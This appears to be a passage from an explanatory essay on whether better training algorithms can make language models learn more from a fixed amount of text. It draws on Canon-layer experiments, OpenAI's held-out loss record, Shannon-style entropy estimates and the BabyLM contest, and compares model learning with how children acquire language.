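
A recent change to the transformer gives better evidence, because the comparison kept the text fixed and used a trillion tokens of it. In an ordinary transformer, a token's representation can draw on the tokens before it only through attention, a general mechanism for looking anywhere in the preceding text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, added a direct connection between neighbours, called a Canon layer. It mixes the internal representation h of each token with those of the three tokens before it:

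h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_{t−1} + w₂h_{t−2} + w₃h_{t−3}

Each component of h has its own learned weights w. Canon layers increase the number of parameters by at most 0.15% and, in an efficient implementation, the time per training step by 2.1 to 3.3%. The new recipe also reduces the model's use of its usual method for encoding word order.

Allen-Zhu trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, one with the new recipe and one without, and found when the new model reached the old one's final score on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The last column gives the reduction in training text as a data efficiency multiplier.

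| Parameters | Training tokens | Final MMLU, ordinary | Final MMLU, with Canon layers | Tokens saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5% | 47.0% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5% | 46.8% | 37% | 1.6 |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2% | 56.1% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6% | 62.4% | 28% | 1.4 |

The saving shows no clear sign of shrinking as models grow. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model with Canon layers trained on one trillion tokens did better than an ordinary model trained on two trillion, although the two runs used different batch sizes and learning rates. The ordinary models' results alone might have suggested that a model of this size could learn little more from this kind of text.

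These results count against premise 4 at about 600 times the scale of Kim and colleagues' largest dataset, but the gains are modest. A multiplier of 1.4 would remove only about 12% of the reducible loss that comes from limited data, if the corrected Chinchilla law applied and the multiplier were the same for loss as for MMLU. Allen-Zhu also cites Nvidia's finding that changing the dataset raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 3 to 7 points. Canon layers raised a similar average by 0.8 points, so changing the data made more difference, as in Patel and Han's comparison.

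Allen-Zhu warns that claimed savings on this scale tend to shrink when researchers tune the older method as carefully as the new one. New optimisers had reportedly saved 29 to 50% of training, but a later comparison with well-tuned baselines found savings of at most 9% for the main type in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu therefore trained every model at its best two learning rates, and in all four settings the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score than the best run without them. None of the settings included repeated passes with strong weight decay, so the results don't show whether an ordinary transformer trained that way could catch up on the same text.

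A small experiment can also miss a real gain. In an earlier comparison, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the difference between random seeds. Betker's observation that different architectures trained on the same data end up alike may partly reflect tests that are too insensitive to separate them.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

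In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on a held-out sample of its internal code. Because the sample is the same for every model, the losses are an unusually direct record of progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives more of the figures, along with scores on an index of general capabilities that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Held-out loss | Capability index |
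|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| The model behind OpenAI's 2026 results in mathematics | about 0.76 | |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and the 2026 model gave it 47%.

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

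The slow period shows that a flat loss curve does not mean models have reached a limit. GPT-4.5 came out about two years after GPT-4 and was larger, but its loss was only about 0.03 lower. Within two years, the loss had fallen by more than another 0.1, so the entropy of the code was not what had held the earlier models back.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that automate research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar but more detailed account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The sharp acceleration would then come from releasing many ordinary improvements at once, along with a delayed increase in computation.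 gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives should have to improve on, not as an established fact.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how the loss was measured. The held-out sample is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, the average token is harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the later fall would look more exceptional. But the 2024 tokenizer change would not explain the large fall itself.

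The record also covers only pretraining. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. A flat loss curve can therefore hide large gains from later stages of training.

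### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

OpenAI's record cannot show whether better algorithms can overcome a fixed dataset, because the training text, the computation and the algorithms all changed between GPT-3.5 and the latest models. OpenAI has not said how much text it used to train each model or how often it repeated any of that text. Adding more computer code to the training text could by itself lower a loss measured on code.

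Outsiders can't tell whether these developers were short of text. According to IT之家, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations are enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of text. But Patel and Han say that leading developers use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter, to keep their models small and economical to run. At that upper limit, the same number of operations would cover about 180 trillion tokens, more than half of the stock.

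A controlled comparison would train models on the same text, perhaps a trillion tokens, with a recipe from 2022 and a recipe from 2026. Both recipes would need equal compute, enough for many passes over the text, so that the amount of text limits performance. The researchers would have to tune the older recipe as thoroughly as the newer one, including its weight decay and number of passes, because weak baselines have exaggerated many other gains. They would measure loss per byte on the same held-out text, so that a change of tokenizer did not affect the comparison. Repeating the experiment with 100 billion tokens would show whether the newer recipe's advantage shrinks as the dataset grows.

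Two more runs would separate the other causes. Training the 2022 recipe on the same text with only a 2022 computing budget would show how much computation contributed, and training it on newer text would show how much the data contributed. Patel and Han's grid uses this design, but its runs are too short for the amount of text to limit the results. Kim and colleagues did make text the limiting factor, but used at most 1.6 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu used a trillion tokens and the same text for both methods, but tested only one change to the recipe and did not study repetition.

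Leading developers may already have much of the evidence. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR examined internal figures on data efficiency as well as computation. It found no sign that a limit on data would significantly slow progress over the following 12 months, though it was not confident in that judgement. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

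## How far current training is from the ceiling

Past progress does not show how much more a model could learn from the same text. To estimate this, researchers can compare a model's loss with the entropy of text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, or compare models with people, who learn a language from far fewer words. It is hard to get a reliable figure from either comparison.

### Guessing the next letter

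*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) describes how Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game. A volunteer saw the start of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right. Shannon recorded the number of guesses and moved on to the next letter. The passages used only the 26 letters and the space.

The number of guesses measures entropy because the list of counts could replace the text. Suppose the volunteer had a twin who always guessed in exactly the same way. Given only the list "1, 1, 4, 1, 2", the twin could rebuild the passage by making the same guesses and stopping each time at the right one. The passage therefore contains no more information than the list. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy H in bits per letter satisfies

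Σ i (q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

For example, if a volunteer finds 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second, and 5% each on the third and fourth, the entropy is between 0.50 and 1.02 bits per letter. The lower limit assumes the volunteer always guesses letters from most to least probable. People do this only roughly, so the true entropy could be below 0.50 bits.

*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives Shannon's limits as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when volunteers could see about 100 letters. It also lists later estimates based on betting, compression and string matching. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which people played Shannon's game online. *Computing Entropy Rate Of Symbol Sources & A Distribution-free Limit Theorem* (2014) applied a statistical algorithm to two famous texts. *Data Compression and Entropy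 Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* repeatedly replaced the most frequent pair of symbols with a new symbol, much as many tokenizers build their vocabulary.

To compare these figures with a language model's loss, they have to be in the same unit:

nats per token = bits per character × characters per token × ln 2

For a token of four characters, this means multiplying by 2.77.

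| Method | Text | Bits per character | Nats per four-character token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, Shannon | Printed English | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Guessing online, Ren and colleagues | English | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| Betting, Cover and King | English | 1.25 to 1.35 | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| Compression, Teahan and Cleary | English | 1.46 | 4.0 |
| String matching, Kontoyiannis | One author | 1.77 | 4.9 |
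| Statistical algorithm | King James Bible | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| Statistical algorithm | Shakespeare | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Pair substitution, extrapolated | Mostly novels | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Scaling-law fits, Kim and colleagues | Web text | 0.68 to 0.71 | 1.89 to 1.96 |

Much of the variation in entropy estimates comes from the methods. For the King James Bible, one method gave 1.05 bits per letter, while an earlier one had given 1.73. A weak predictor makes text look more random than it is, because the patterns it misses are counted as randomness. Measured losses are therefore only upper limits on the entropy of the text. Language models have already lowered those limits. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.716 bits per byte on Wikipedia, far below what people achieved in the online guessing game, though on different text.

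The lowest figures in the table come from extrapolation. Pair substitution reached about 1.8 bits per character after 6,000 substitutions, and the 0.7 figure is a guess at where a very slow decline would end. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from at most 1.6 billion tokens, but their floors are within Shannon's range. The SoftQ formula's floor of 0.306 nats per token would be about 0.11 bits per character. That is less than a fifth of Shannon's lower limit, which is a reason to doubt the floor, although Shannon's limit is not strict.

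The conversion to nats per token is also rough. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a tokenizer split 10 million words into 19.5 million tokens, or 1.95 per word. The tokenizers of large models typically produce about 1.3. If the average loss is 4 nats per word, it is 2.05 nats per token at 1.95 tokens per word and 3.08 at 1.3, although the text is equally predictable. Web text also has punctuation, digits and capitals, which Shannon left out, and a model can see thousands of preceding words instead of the 100 letters in Shannon's experiment.

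The floor also depends on the kind of text. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 nats per token, half of Kim and colleagues' floor for web text, because code is much more predictable.

### Why a small gain near the floor can matter

OpenAI says it does not know the entropy of the code on which it measures its models, so the lowest loss they could reach is unknown. Their loss on that code has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76. If the lowest possible loss is 0.70, that drop eliminated 79% of GPT-3.5's reducible loss, but if it is 0.40, the drop eliminated only 39%.

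OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but each small reduction to bring a larger increase in ability. This is plausible because the average loss counts every token equally. Suppose a proof has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 determine whether it works and the rest are routine. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of the 20 right, it will get them all right about once in a million attempts. Raising that chance to 95% lowers the average loss by only 0.006 nats, but raises the success rate to 36%.

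However, a model could also improve by 0.006 nats by learning how programmers format dates. The loss alone does not distinguish between these cases. OpenAI's evidence is that new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared as its losses fell below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI is right, a further improvement of less than 0.1 nats could be important.

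### The limit for a finite dataset

Even if researchers knew the entropy of text exactly, it would not be the limit for a finite dataset, from which a learner can only partly infer the true probabilities of the next token. Let θ stand for everything about those probabilities that the learner's prior leaves open. If the prior is correct, the lowest expected loss on new text is

lowest loss = H(next token | θ) + I(θ; next token | dataset)

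The first term is the entropy of text. The second is how much a learner who had made full use of the dataset would still learn from the next token. After 100 tosses of the coin with an unknown bias, the two terms are about 0.693 and 0.005 nats. More data or a better prior shrinks the second term.

Part of the second term comes from facts that the dataset doesn't determine. Suppose one token in 1,000 states such a fact. A predictor with full knowledge of the world would give the right token a probability of 90%, while the best possible learner would give it 1%. This difference adds 0.0045 nats to the learner's average loss, and a better algorithm can't remove that loss unless its prior contains the facts.

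Nobody can calculate the second term for human text, because nobody can write down the right prior. Fitting a curve doesn't give it either, because the curve's asymptote depends on the training recipe. In Kim and colleagues' work, the asymptote was 3.43 for a single model and 3.17 for ensembles trained on the same tokens, and another recipe may lower it further.

Experiments can therefore show that a certain loss is achievable with a dataset, but they can't rule out a lower one. That would take a lower bound like the one for the coin, which nobody has for human text.

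### How many words a person needs

People are another kind of evidence, because they learn to speak well from very little language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five. BabyLM, a yearly contest for models trained on little text, estimates that Chinchilla, a 2022 model, was trained on over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

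This ratio is not a data efficiency multiplier, because the child and the model end up with different abilities. Llama 3 can answer questions about organic chemistry and Roman law that no five-year-old can answer. Much of a model's training text goes into learning facts that a child never learns. A fairer comparison gives both learners a similar number of words and tests them on things both could have learned.

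*Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) invited researchers to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words. The organisers supply text that is mostly speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories, recorded conversation and Simple English Wikipedia. Entrants may use other text, so the contest limits the size of the dataset without fixing its contents.

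Since 2025, BabyLM models may train on at most ten times their word limit, counting repetitions, which usually means ten epochs. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) justifies this rule on the grounds that more computation led to better results in 2024, which favoured wealthy teams, and that children do not hear every sentence hundreds of times.

### Which BabyLM methods have worked

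The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The 2025 winners on language tasks also changed the training objective. The winner with 100 million words was a diffusion model, and the winner with 10 million was trained with the words it found hardest to predict hidden more often. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams instead tried presenting text in order of difficulty, as a school curriculum does, but that the most effective entries changed the architecture or the objective. The table gives average scores on the language tasks.

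| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner on language tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so its data efficiency multiplier on these tests is more than 10. The organisers describe their GPT-2 model as a naive baseline, and a well-tuned GPT-2 would probably lower that figure. The 2025 winner beat GPT-BERT by only a point with 10 million words and was well behind it with 100 million.

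These results may understate what an algorithm can learn from so little text. The contest stops training after about ten epochs, while several of the best recipes for repeated data used 16 or more.

As of 8 September 2026, the top model trained on 10 million words came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that planned and ran its own research. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 42.25 on the 2026 average. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. The 2026 average includes two measures of how closely a model resembles people and is not comparable with the scores in the table. During training, Qiushi Engine hid more of the nearby words so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

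The multilingual track is less relevant to the question of a strictly fixed dataset. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first when it was submitted, 11 points above its baseline. It used a larger model that read single characters, and had a separate language model summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. That language model had been trained on far more text than the contest allows, so some of the gain probably came from outside information.

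### The gap that remains

The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the answer key almost 90% of the time, and their majority judgment agrees with it 96% of the time. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 100-million-word models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so more text may not close the gap between models and people.

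The models do worse on the rarer structures that linguists use to study children. A child who hears "The dog that is barking is hungry" can form the question "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", which requires moving the second "is" rather than the first. Models trained on under 100 million words barely beat chance at this, and more text within that range did not help. Five-year-olds have usually mastered such grammar after about 50 million words.

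World knowledge is also weak. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its best model trained on 100 million words scored 59.54 on EWoK, which tests whether context changes a model's judgement about everyday situations. This was the highest score in its track at the time, but guessing would score 50. In the 10-million-word track, the top ten models scored between 36 and 41 on a test of physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5.

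Researchers draw different conclusions from the contest. Wilcox (2025) argues that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet the way people do. Bazin and colleagues emphasise that models still fall short of people, especially on the rare structures. Both descriptions fit the scores, because BLiMP mostly tests common patterns.

### Whether people are a fair comparison

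Children start with a prior from evolution. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is consistent with countless grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule out most of those grammars. Language models seem to start with less suitable preferences. In BabyLM's 2023 tests, most entries tended to generalise from surface features, such as whether "the" comes before "a", rather than from grammatical structure.

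The comparison is still useful even though the child inherits a prior, because developers are free to use any prior with a strictly fixed dataset. The child's prior may also be fairly compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each is 750 megabytes, or about 1/80,000 the size of Llama 3's training text. Only a small part of the genome can be specific to learning. But nobody knows how to write this prior into a training program.

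Children also see, touch and move, so most of what a five-year-old has experienced in over 20,000 waking hours is not in the 50 million words. *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) describes a model that learned to match words to objects from 61 hours of video from one child's helmet camera, about 1% of the child's waking hours over a year and a half.

Adding pictures to the training data has not closed the gap so far. No entry in BabyLM's text-and-image track beat the organisers' baselines, according to Choshen and colleagues. But the track had very few entries, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a toy while a parent talks about it. In 2026, researchers tested advanced models on more realistic material, about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by infants and toddlers, and the models did worse than they do on tidier data,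 according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*. However, children born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight alone can't explain how people learn from so few words.

Children can also ask questions and notice when people misunderstand them, which gives them outside feedback. BabyLM tested a simple version of this in 2025. In the winning method, a small model completed stories and a larger one scored them. The small model reached 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached without such feedback. The larger model only scored coherence, readability and creativity, which is much less feedback than a parent provides.

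Even the number of times a child experiences a sentence is uncertain, because the brain may replay memories. According to Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé*, Princeton researchers trained models on recordings from the first 1,000 days of children's lives and got modest results until they replayed short pieces of audio. The models then learned to recognise thousands of words. If people do something similar, part of their advantage over models comes from extra computation on the same experience, which a training algorithm could copy without new data.
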